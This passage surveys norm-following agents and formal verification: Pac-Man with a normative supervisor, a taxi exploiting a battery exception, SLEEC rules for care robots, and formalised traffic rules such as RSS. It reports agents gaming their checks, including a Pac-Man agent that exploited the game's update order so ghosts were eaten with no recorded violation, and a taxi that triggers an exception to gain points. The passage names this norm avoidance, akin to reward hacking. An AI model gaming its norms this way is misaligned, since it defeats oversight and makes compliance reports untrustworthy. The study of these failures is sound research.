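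For the small maze, the model checker PRISM could probably have calculated the exact chance that a given trained agent eats the ghost. Pac-Man, the ghost and the food pellets can form at most 15 × 15 × 2¹¹ = 460,800 arrangements. Tracking how long the ghost stays scared would multiply that number, but PRISM can often handle many millions of states.

Two failures in the large maze came from how the agents learned. One learner gave the norm strict priority over the score and stayed at its starting point, where it could not eat anything. It complied perfectly, like the taxi that never leaves the depot. In the other failure, Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, but the agent kept avoiding both ghosts because its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts in 1,000 games, along with 20 orange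 ones that were still forbidden. The supervisor could already tell the ghosts apart when it blocked moves, because its facts included their colours.

### When every move breaks the norm

An agent with blocking, trained for 250 games, also ate 43 ghosts in an earlier set of 1,000 games in the large maze. The supervisor saves a record whenever it finds no permitted move, and Neufeld established from these records that Pac-Man had been trapped every time.

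Neufeld also proved that only two kinds of position leave a vegan Pac-Man without a permitted move. Either scared ghosts close in from both sides in a corridor or corner, or a single scared ghost blocks the way out of a dead end. Anywhere else there are at least three exits, and two ghosts cannot block them all. The trials complement the proof by measuring how often the agent gets into the positions that force a violation.

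When no move is permitted, the supervisor chooses the "lesser evil", the move that breaks the fewest rules. Neufeld proves that the slower version always finds this move, but there is no such general proof for the faster version used in the Pac-Man games.

Counting broken rules makes the result depend on how the rules are written. To protect blue ghosts more than orange ones, Neufeld added a second rule against eating blue ghosts, so that eating one broke two rules. The agent then ate 2 blue and 34 orange ghosts in 1,000 games, and both blue ones were in dead ends where it had no orange ghost to eat instead. But someone who splits a long norm into two for readability also doubles its weight, perhaps without noticing.

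Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, make such priorities explicit. They use answer set programming, in which a programmer describes what a solution must look like and a solver finds one. They write norms as weak constraints, which a solution may violate for a penalty. Each constraint has a level and a weight, and the solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level before it considers the next. In one of their examples, a duty to take a child to hospital sits a level above a promise to have dinner with a friend, so no number of broken dinner promises could outweigh it. The solver compares violations on the same level by their total weight.

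Hatschka and colleagues used this encoding to filter Pac-Man's moves and found performance comparable to that of the earlier supervisor and "ethically preferable results". Which results are preferable depends on how the programmer ranks the norms.

The 43 violations were unavoidable by the time they happened, but Pac-Man could have prevented them by leaving the power pellets alone, because ghosts become scared only when it eats one. It can win without eating any power pellets. The supervisor has the same weakness as the rescue robot, which simulated one action at a time and walked into positions from which it could not help. Neufeld tried banning the squares with power pellets. The agent then ate no ghosts in 1,000 games but won only 13.9% of them. It had not trained with the ban, and when the supervisor blocked its preferred move, its second choice was sometimes to stand still until a ghost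 caught it.

### Ghosts eaten without a violation

After training for only 100 games, an agent was tested on 100 more in which Pac-Man was allowed to eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. Pac-Man ate one blue ghost, and the supervisor recorded no violation. Neufeld traced this to the order in which the program updates the game. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's square together, the ghost becomes scared before the program decides who eats whom. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor approved the move, so no rule forbade it.

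After more training, the agent played 1,000 games without eating a blue ghost. A tester who saw only those games would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

The fault mattered when Neufeld had the supervisor block moves during training as well as play. In the small maze, this agent won 80.5% of its games, but it ate 138 ghosts in 1,000 games without any reported violations. It had learned to meet the ghost at the power pellet because the supervisor blocked every other way to earn the 200 points. When Neufeld added a rule against entering the pellet's square, the agent ate no ghosts and won 81.2% of its games.

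Blocking forbidden moves during training also failed to teach the agent the norm. With the supervisor switched off after training, the agent ate 478 ghosts in 1,000 games. It had never been able to try the forbidden moves, so their Q-values stayed at their initial value of zero. When every permitted move had a negative value, a forbidden move therefore had the highest value.

A model checker could have found the power-pellet fault if its model had updated the game in the same order as the real program. It would have missed the fault if the ghosts in the model had become scared one step later.

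### What a temporal formula leaves out

A designer has to state requirements about whole runs to keep Pac-Man out of traps, and temporal logic is designed for this. Neufeld uses another game to show that temporal logic does not capture all norms. In this game, a merchant has to carry goods through a forest to market. The merchant must avoid areas with bandits, but if bandits attack, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. The only way out of its home area passes through bandit territory, and later it can choose between a second dangerous area and a safe detour.

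The formula □¬danger, "never be in danger", keeps the merchant at home. The formula □(danger → negotiate) lets it leave, but the most profitable route that satisfies this formula runs through both dangerous areas. The merchant is meant to cross the first area because it must, hand over its goods, and then take the detour. The duty to negotiate is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once another norm has been broken but does not excuse the breach. Together, the ban on danger and the duty to negotiate rank the unacceptable runs, which a single formula can only separate from the acceptable ones.

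The supervisor's slower version produced the intended route. The game has no random events, so one run was enough to show how this merchant behaves on this map.

Neufeld also proves that no temporal operator can stand for "it is obligatory that". A run that complies with "p is obligatory" also complies with "p is not obligatory", because nobody can violate the absence of a duty. If formulas were true of exactly the runs that comply with the statements they translate, a formula and its negation would both be true of this run, which is impossible. Formulas such as □(zone50 → speed ≤ 50) are unaffected, because they describe the runs that keep a norm and do not express the norm itself. Neufeld gives an algorithm that derives such formulas from a set of norms, though its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the set.

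### Theorems about whole policies

Some methods come with guarantees about the agent's conduct over time, and each guarantee has its own assumptions.

Alshiekh and others introduced shielding in 2018. A program takes a temporal formula and a simplified model of the environment and computes in advance which actions could lead to a violation. The shield then blocks those actions, or replaces them after the agent chooses. Because it looks ahead, a shield could keep Pac-Man out of a corridor where two scared ghosts might trap it. The guarantee holds whatever the agent has learned, but it requires a norm that a safety formula can express, a starting position from which the agent can stay safe, and a model that includes everything the environment might do. In a later version by Jansen and others, the shield blocks only actions that are too likely to lead to a violation, so some risk remains.

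Rodriguez-Soto and others instead build the norm into the reward, a method called ethical embedding. Suppose a taxi earns 20 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per minute. The ordinary road takes 12 minutes. A bus lane, which taxis must not use, takes 4 minutes and incurs a penalty of w points. The road yields 20 − 12 = 8 points and the bus lane 20 − 4 − w = 16 − w, so any penalty above 8 makes the road the better choice. Their theorem, as Neufeld presents it, is that there is always a weight on the norm large enough that any policy maximising the combined reward complies with the norms and earns the most task reward among the policies that comply.

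The theorem assumes that at least one policy complies with every norm, and it applies only to an agent that has found an optimal policy. In the small maze a fully compliant policy existed, since Pac-Man could leave the power pellet alone. The agent trained with penalties still ate 142 ghosts. Blocking prevented nearly all of these captures, so the supervisor had probably been punishing most of them, and 9,000 games had not been enough to reach the policy the theorem describes.

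Neufeld adapts the theorem by calling a policy "ethical" if no other policy has a better expected total of penalties. Such a policy may still break norms when every alternative is worse, and the later dissertation uses the more accurate term "maximally compliant". The total also discounts future penalties, so a policy that breaks the norm twice can count as more compliant than one that breaks it once. With γ = 0.9, for example, two violations seven steps from now weigh 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96, slightly less than one violation now.

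In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) keep the norm separate from the reward. The designer states the norm as a constraint with a probability, for example that the agent reaches its goal and avoids a pit with probability at least 0.99. An agent that meets this constraint may still end up in the pit on one run in a hundred. Their algorithm improves the policy step by step, choosing only among policies that satisfy the constraint. They prove that it converges to a local optimum, so another policy that meets the constraint may do the task better. The proof assumes a finite number of states, a known starting state and policies that always choose the same action in the same state. The method does not yet deal with conflicts between norms.

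### Complying by triggering an exception

Now suppose the taxi may use the bus lane when its battery is below 10%, so that it does not get stranded. The battery is at 11%, and running the heater for two minutes with the windows open would bring it below 10%.

| Plan | Minutes | Violations | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ordinary road | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Take the bus lane at once | 4 | 1 | 16 − w |
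| Run down the battery, then take the bus lane | 6 | 0 | 14 |

For any penalty w above 2, the best plan is to run down the battery. Raising the penalty does not help, because this plan scores 6 points more than the ordinary road at any w. Neufeld's supervisor would not intervene either, because no rule forbids using the heater, and once the battery is low, the exception overrides the ban on the bus lane.

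Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and likens it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designer did not intend. Alcaraz noticed the problem while building an agent that learns to follow the norms of several stakeholders, such as its user, its manufacturer and the police. Software advisers give arguments for and against applying a norm in the current state, and the agent learns from their verdict. The design, which Alcaraz tested in simulated taxi environments, relies heavily on exceptions, since one argument can suspend a norm and another can reinstate it. Each argument depends on facts, some of which the agent may be able to change.

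A contrary-to-duty obligation does not create the same incentive. Hatschka and colleagues discuss a standard example in which a cottage must not have a fence, any fence it does have must be white, and cottages by the sea are exempt. An owner who paints a fence white has still broken the first rule, while an owner by the sea has broken none. Turning the taxi's exception into a contrary-to-duty obligation would therefore stop the taxi from gaining by the trick, but it would also penalize a taxi whose battery had run low in ordinary service, the case the exception was meant for.

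Alcaraz's test settings differ in three ways: whether the agent or something outside it causes the exception, whether the agent could reach its goal while complying fully, and whether it has a second goal that forces it through a state where the exception applies.

The third feature makes avoidance hard to define. Suppose the taxi also has a parcel to deliver, and the trip drains its battery. The taxi has caused the exception, but through legitimate work, and its later use of the bus lane looks the same as that of the taxi with the open windows. A penalty for using any exception the taxi caused would stop the trick by reducing that plan's value to 14 − w, but it would also penalise the parcel delivery.

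One way to separate the two cases is to train a second taxi without the exception and compare their behaviour. The second taxi would still deliver the parcel, but it would have no reason to run the heater with the windows open. This comparison has gaps too, because the first taxi might deliver the parcel before the passenger's trip instead of after it, purely to drain the battery in time. The two taxis would then run their errands in a different order, although each errand was legitimate.

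Alcaraz proposes and compares several ways to reduce norm avoidance, and lists formal guarantees as future work.

### Whether a proof would have caught it

The taxi could have been proved compliant even with the battery trick, because the formula □(buslane → battery < 10) is true of every run in which the taxi uses the trick. A shield built from that formula, or a probabilistic constraint based on the same rule, would let the taxi run down its battery. By the embedding theorem, an optimal agent will choose the highest-scoring compliant policy, which here includes the trick, so a better learner would find it more reliably.

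Model checking can still help if the engineer checks a different property, such as whether the taxi ever runs the heater with the windows open and then enters the bus lane. The search would immediately return a counterexample, but she must already have thought of the trick to write that property. Comparing the policies with and without the exception could reveal a trick she had not imagined, though someone would still have to decide which differences were legitimate.

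A person watching the taxi would probably notice it heating an empty car park, but a table of results would show only zero violations and a high average score. The Pac-Man game counted the ghosts eaten independently of the supervisor's violation reports, which is how Neufeld discovered that the agent was exploiting the power pellet. A similar check for the taxi might compare how often it uses the exception with how often batteries run low on taxis that gain nothing from the exception.

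## Rules for care robots, checked before the robot is

In the Pac-Man and taxi worlds, the programmers wrote the norms themselves. The norms for a care robot also have to come from lawyers, ethicists, carers and patients, whose demands can contradict each other. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have developed a language for such norms that both lawyers and computers can read. They call norms written in it SLEEC rules, because they may be social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. Software can check the rules against each other before anyone has built the robot. It can later check a robot's design against the rules.

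### From two principles to a pair of curtains

Suppose a panel of experts wants a robot that helps people dress at home to respect their privacy and autonomy. A programmer cannot implement either principle directly. In a method that Townsend and others published in 2022, the panel goes through the robot's abilities and asks where each one touches a principle. This robot can open the curtains on request, which respects the user's autonomy but may expose her to the street. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, give a rule that amounts to this:

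- When the user asks, open the curtains within 60 seconds,
- unless she is underdressed, in which case refuse within 30 seconds,
- unless she is highly distressed, in which case open them within 60 seconds after all.

The first exception protects her privacy. The second overrides it because a refusal could add to her distress.

When the rule depends on whether the user is underdressed or distressed, the robot looks up the answer. The language assumes that an answer is always available at once, and the rule treats it as true. But both words are vague, so someone has to supply the counts-as rules that connect them to what a camera or a heart-rate monitor can detect. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) suggests that each user score her own clothes and set a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a T-shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) make her dressed, while one sock (0.12)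 and a hat (0.11) do not. This makes the boundary explicit and personal, though the robot still has to recognise the clothes.

### A conflict between two timed rules

Getir Yaman and colleagues look for conflicts by translating each rule into tock-CSP, a notation that defines which sequences of events the rule allows. An event called tock marks each unit of time. The model checker FDR then runs two rules side by side and searches for a dead end, where one rule requires an event that the other forbids.

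One of their examples is a firefighting drone with these two rules:

- If the battery becomes critical and the air is below 25 °C, head home within one minute.
- After sounding the alarm, do not head home for five minutes.

The first rule saves the drone for later work when there is no sign of a fire nearby. The second spares the operators, who may be standing at the home base, from a blaring alarm. FDR found this counterexample, in which a tock is one second:

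| Second | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Battery critical, air at 20 °C | The drone must head home by second 60 |
| 13 | Alarm sounds | The drone must not head home before second 313 |
| 60 | Deadline arrives | The drone breaks one rule or the other |

The drone could have avoided this by leaving within the first 13 seconds. If the alarm comes first, the drone may be unable to avoid it. If the battery becomes critical in cool air during the four minutes after the alarm, the drone must leave within a minute, and the ban covers that whole minute. This is a timed version of the problem facing the care-facility robot, which had to leave the room and hold a device at the same moment.

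FDR compares only two rules at a time. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, check the whole set together. They translate the rules into logic and have a solver search for a course of events that meets given conditions. Several kinds of fault then become questions for the solver:

- **Conflict.** Can events reach a point where a rule applies and every possible continuation breaks some rule?
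- **Redundancy.** Can the robot break this rule while keeping all the others? If it cannot, the rule adds nothing. Suppose the robot must signal as soon as someone asks for open curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A further rule to open them within 30 minutes of the request is redundant, but it would not be if the 20 minutes became 40.
- **Over-restrictiveness.** Can the robot do what its designers want without breaking a rule? Suppose they want it to stay with a fallen person for half an hour. If it must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call, it will always be gone by minute 25.
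- **Insufficiency.** Can a particular harm occur while the robot keeps every rule? If so, the solver returns an example.

The solver can answer the last two questions only for purposes and harms that somebody has listed. Its search for conflicts also leaves out the class that Feng and colleagues call transitive, so conflicts may remain even when it finds none.

### Eight people and 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tried their tool on nine systems, including a dressing robot, a forest-protection drone, a hospital triage system and a monitor for drivers' attention. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They worked in small teams and wrote 15 to 39 rules for each system, 233 in all. Each team reviewed its rules by hand before running the tool. The tool took less than a minute per system, and the team then decided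 which of the reported faults were real.

| Fault | Reported | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that always leads to a conflict when it applies | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict in particular circumstances | 20 | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 2 |
| Insufficiency | 44 | 38 |

(The accepted faults add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62.)

The people who wrote the rules had read them carefully without noticing the 20 conflicts. Each conflict arose only for particular values of two or three measures, out of 20 to 33, which helps explain why the teams missed them. More than half of the accepted faults were gaps, and 60% of the repairs added a rule. Deciding whether something was a gap could take a long discussion. One team had to decide whether it was bad to let patients disconnect their health sensors.

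All eight rule writers co-authored the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them apart from the co-authors who developed the tool, but they were still judging their own project. The study had no control group and no independent list of faults to show how many the tool had missed. The results are therefore good evidence that the tool finds faults people recognise, but weak evidence about any faults that remain after it has finished.

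Getir Yaman and colleagues report similar acceptance for FDR. Five experts from fields including law, ethics and psychology wrote rules for the drone and for a dressing robot, and the researchers added some of their own. FDR found 8 conflicts and 22 redundancies among 17 drone rules, and 3 conflicts and 6 redundancies among 21 dressing rules. The experts accepted all of these findings. However, the dressing robot's conflicts arose because experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's abilities, not because their values differed.

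### ALMI, from assent to an emergency call

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) follow one robot through all five stages of the process. The robot, ALMI, is a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. People make important decisions at every stage.

In the first stage, the developers decide what the robot will be able to sense and do. ALMI's developers worked with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two uses: helping to cook a pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or a fire.

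In the second stage, a panel finds a proxy for each principle, meaning something the robot can detect or do that stands in for it. For autonomy, the proxy is whether the user assents to a call for help. The panel then writes rules, including these:

- When the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

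No software can determine whether assent is a good proxy for autonomy in someone who has just fallen and may be confused.

The formal checks, in the third stage, reveal two faults. One occurs when the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off within the next two minutes. The ban on calling then covers the whole period in which the robot must call. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, but a person's refusal then counts for only a minute, even when there is no fire. Letting a fire cancel the ban would respect the refusal for longer. Both repairs make the rules consistent, so the choice between them is ethical.

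The second fault is that an unconscious person cannot assent. The rule would therefore prevent the robot from making a call for four minutes, and nothing would require it to call afterwards. This can be repaired by applying the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a way to tell whether they are, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to detect a reply. If the network mistakes a groan for an answer, the robot will follow the rule and not call.

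In the fourth stage, engineers connect the rules to the robot's sensors, use the rules to label training data, and build guardrails that block forbidden actions. In the paper's description, ALMI's guardrail blocks the emergency call unless the person assents or a smoke alarm takes priority. This description omits the condition about responsiveness, which fixed the rule for an unconscious person, and adds a priority for fire that the written rule lacks. The description may only be a loose summary, but a guardrail built exactly as described would bring back a fault that the third stage had removed.

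The fifth stage checks a model of the robot's design against the rules. In an illustrative design, the robot finishes what it is doing before it responds to an emergency. The check returns a run in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to call, which is one minute too late. The engineers would have to revise the design and check it again. The example does not include a version of ALMI that passes. When a design does pass, existing tools can translate it into code.

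Getir Yaman and colleagues completed this stage for their dressing robot. Only 5 of its 16 remaining rules concerned abilities in the design, which satisfied four of these and broke one. In the run that exposed this, the user had fallen and agreed to a call for help. The design required the call within a minute, but a rule about interrupted dressing delayed it for two minutes to give the user time to agree to try again. A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict. Someone else might have changed the dressing rule instead, because a person who has fallen needs help more than another attempt at dressing. FDR can establish that the design and the rule conflict, but not which of them should change.

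### Enforcing the rules on a running robot

A robot can behave differently from its design even if the design passed every check. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the rules in a separate program that runs alongside the robot. Like the Pac-Man supervisor, the program applies the rules to facts such as "the user is sleeping", but it also sends the robot tasks that override the robot's current plans.

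The researchers' example is a humanoid robot that guides diabetic patients through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. They wrote nine rules and revised them after interviewing four experts. One interview led to a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. The experts sometimes disagreed. Two thought that not sharing medical data without consent protected the patient's autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement. The researchers adopted the legal view.

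They then generated 750 test cases by setting the facts in the rules to random values. The program required the expected action in all 750. On average, the robot received its instruction 76 milliseconds after the facts changed, and 99% of the delays were at most 93 milliseconds. A further 5,500 tests used artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed small for sets as large as those people have written.

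By the 3/n rule, 750 tests without an error bound the error rate at 0.4%. The tests used random combinations of facts, so this bound does not carry over to the situations that arise in a rehabilitation centre. A test program supplied the facts instead of the robot's sensors, so the tests could not reveal sensor errors, such as mistaking a resting patient for a sleeping one. The researchers demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype did not yet implement time limits. The tests show that the program applies the rules quickly and exactly as the researchers interpret them.

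### What "unless" means

That interpretation matters, because other researchers read "unless" differently. The demonstrated rule covers a patient who is not exercising:

- Show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage him,
- unless he has already had encouragement, in which case ask him what he wants,
- unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

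In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, the last exception that is true always wins. De Sanctis and colleagues adopt a translation into classical logic from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023). In their version, an exception takes effect only if all the exceptions before it are also true. For a patient with physical problems, the two readings have these results:

| Situation | Last true exception wins | Each exception needs the ones before it |
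|---|---|---|
| Finished the repetitions | Alert a nurse | Show the next exercise |
| Did too few, no encouragement yet | Alert a nurse | Encourage him |
| Did too few, already encouraged | Alert a nurse | Alert a nurse |

On the second reading, the robot urges a patient to continue even when he has stopped because he is hurt. De Sanctis and colleagues say the order is deliberate because it helps the robot distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem and avoids needless interruptions. They add that the robot's main software, not these rules, should handle severe problems. That may be a sensible design, but a nurse who reads the rule could easily expect the other behaviour. She would not learn of the difference from the 750 tests, because their expected answers followed the same reading as the program. The curtains rule would not expose it either, because its second exception restores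 the original response and the robot behaves the same on both readings.

Assadi and Inverardi object to a third reading, which treats "unless" as "or". Let p be "the curtains open", q "she is undressed" and r "she is highly distressed". A rule with two exceptions could then mean

p ∨ q ∨ r

or it could mean

(p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r).

Suppose the user is undressed but calm, and the robot keeps the curtains closed. The first formula is true because q is true. The second is false because neither p nor r is true. So the robot has kept the rule according to the first formula and broken it according to the second.

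Assadi and Inverardi would replace "unless" with a chain of "if", "then" and "else". If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains; otherwise, if she is not highly distressed, it keeps them closed; otherwise, it opens them. A programmer can read this only one way, but whoever rewrites a rule in this form must first find out which reading its authors meant. Getir Yaman and colleagues considered "if" and "else", but the lawyers, ethicists and others who helped design their language strongly preferred "unless" because they found rules with several exceptions easier to read that way. A tool could satisfy both groups by keeping "unless" in the written rule and showing the rule's authors a table of outcomes like the one above.

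### Consistent rules that are still wrong

A consistency check would not flag a rule that tells the robot to open the curtains on every request, whatever the user is wearing, because the rule conflicts with no other. Getir Yaman and colleagues call their consistency checks "validation", but validation usually also means checking whether the rules are the right ones. The insufficiency check partly does this, but only for harms that someone has thought of. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their nine rules may miss ethically relevant situations. Each exception added to cover such situations gives a learning agent another opportunity for norm avoidance.

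The method's proponents concede much of this. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* calls an ethical review of the whole system essential even when the rules have a precise logical form. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's view that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they ask for formal criteria for deciding when a rule set is sufficient. They also regard cancelling a robot as a good outcome if its stakeholders cannot agree on the rules. These are reasonable replies to the charge that the method promises too much, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that such a process is the only way to ensure that an agent acts as a human moral agent would. The paper does not support that claim with a comparison to other methods.

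Some gaps come from knowledge so obvious that nobody writes it down. Suppose one rule says to mute notifications when the battery is low, and another says to send the user a warning. A person can tell that the warning will not get through, but the formal checks treat the two actions as unrelated names and find no conflict. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, asked a language model to suggest relations between actions like these, and GPT-4 identified this one. The model also tended to suggest relations that did not exist, so the researchers filter its suggestions for logical consistency and have the people who wrote the rules approve the rest.

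Language models can also explain the faults. A counterexample from FDR is a list of event names and tocks, which means little to most lawyers. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) present a tool that describes the scenario in plain language and suggests two repairs. They tested it with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, who had 25 minutes to repair each set of rules. Each group resolved all four planted conflicts with the tool and two without it.

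This result is encouraging but very preliminary. Both groups used the tool first and worked without it second, so fatigue may have exaggerated the difference, or practice may have reduced it. Participants also reported problems with the syntax of the suggestions. The study measured whether the conflicts disappeared, and a bad repair can remove them as well as a good one. If the tool suggested shortening ALMI's ban to one minute, a tired panel might accept the change without noticing how it affects the user's refusal.

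It is also uncertain whether other people could write such rules as successfully. The teams behind these studies overlap, and the four experts whom De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules. None were patients or nurses. The method and the language have spread, however, at least among researchers. De Sanctis and colleagues applied Townsend's method to a new robot in a new setting, and *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the York language for systems that adapt themselves, including a rule that they explain each adaptation within two minutes.

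A stronger test would be to give the same robot to separate panels and compare the behaviour their rules allow. The five experts who wrote rules for the firefighting drone came closest, because they worked independently at first. Most wrote similar rules, which accounts for many of the 22 redundancies. Getir Yaman and colleagues attribute the similarity to how little the drone could do, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen with a robot that helps people dress, eat and call for help.

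## Driverless cars and traffic law

Legislators wrote traffic law for human drivers and expected courts to settle the doubtful cases, whereas the panels that wrote rules for care robots could choose their words with a computer in mind. Driverless cars also already follow or break traffic law on a large scale. By the middle of 2026, driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo had covered more than 270 million miles, enough to test statistical claims that a hundred handovers of a table leg could not support.

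### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

German traffic regulations forbid a driver who pulls out to overtake to endanger anyone coming up from behind. No sensor measures "endanger". Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, replaced it in two steps. They first wrote the rule in temporal logic, with labels standing in for the vague parts. In simplified form, it reads

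□(pulling out → safe distance behind)

They then defined each label in terms of position, speed and acceleration. A distance counts as safe if the car behind can stop in time when the car in front brakes hard, allowing for the rear car's reaction time.

The researchers used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove that their calculations matched the definitions, and then to generate a monitoring program from those calculations. The monitor takes the cars' recorded or planned movements and determines whether the overtaking car obeys the rule. The theorem is about the monitor and does not guarantee that the car will obey the rule.

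Choosing a distance in metres to stand for "endanger" means adopting a counts-as rule, and the choice can take a lot of work. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers should make sure "the road is sufficiently clear ahead" before they overtake. To make that checkable, *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) models the whole manoeuvre and derives a formula for how far away an oncoming vehicle must be. The formula uses the Code's stopping distance, which includes a human driver's thinking time. A computer that reacts faster could overtake safely in a smaller gap than the formula requires.

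In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle and Road Junction Regulations*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) studied the driver as well as the rule. They wrote three of the Highway Code's junction rules into a BDI agent. They used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, to confirm 18 properties of the design, and AJPF, which had also been used to check the rescue robot, to confirm 12 properties of the agent's program. But all 30 results concern one simulated traffic scenario. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) adds a way to express where vehicles are at a junction, which ordinary temporal logic leaves out.

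Most work on formalizing traffic rules covers a few rules at a time. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which surveys earlier attempts, found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules in the literature.

### How far to stay behind the car in front

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules that they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

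d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

The formula describes a bad case in which the car in front, travelling at speed u, suddenly brakes as hard as any car can, at rate B. The car behind, travelling at v, accelerates at its maximum rate a for the time ρ it takes to respond, then brakes at b, its guaranteed minimum braking rate. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

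Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The car in front can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 56.5 m |
| The rear car manages only 3 m/s² on a wet road | 58.8 m |
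| The car in front is already stationary | 65.4 m |

If a car's software assumes dry-road braking on a wet road, the car can keep a gap of 40.4 m, satisfy the formula it was given, and still hit the car in front. Perception matters just as much, because if the sensors overestimate the gap by 10%, a reading of 40.4 m means a true gap of 36.7 m.

The third assumption concerns other drivers. *Algorithmic Ethics* describes RSS as rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. Human drivers do not follow them, and a driver who cuts in can instantly remove the safe gap. RSS then requires the car behind to brake in a prescribed way and assigns blame to the driver who cut in. It guarantees only that a single car in ordinary traffic will not cause a collision, though the car may still be in one. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) proves a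 similar result for a car pulling over among three others, and the proof depends heavily on the assumption that nobody hits the car from behind.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also restates RSS as norms, with an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. It deliberately leaves out general traffic law, so a car could keep every RSS distance and still run a red light on an empty road.

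Of these proofs, the one in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) is the closest to working software. The paper uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars in a single lane do not collide if they follow RSS. It then translates the model into Python in steps that preserve the proof, and runs the code in a simulator alongside monitors that detect when the simulated cars depart from the model. The theorem therefore applies to the code as well as the model, which the researchers who rewrote the rescue robot's engine by hand could not show for theirs. But the code is a small controller for simulated cars, and none of these works verifies the complete software of a taxi in service.

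### How many miles are enough

Without a proof of the whole car, the case for its safety rests mostly on miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research institute RAND, worked out how many it would take in *Driving to Safety*. Americans were dying in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes

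n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. To measure the rate to within 20% takes far longer, because it requires about 96 deaths, (1.96/0.2)². At the human rate, those would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's published city totals add up to 271 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026. Quartz reported just over 220 million through the end of March, so the fleet was covering about 4 million miles a week and probably passed Kalra and Paddock's threshold in early July.

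That does not complete their test, because the miles included a death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Waymo was not to blame, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's cars also keep to mapped city roads, while the rate of 1.09 covers every road in the country. The company has changed its software many times during those miles, which strictly restarts the count.

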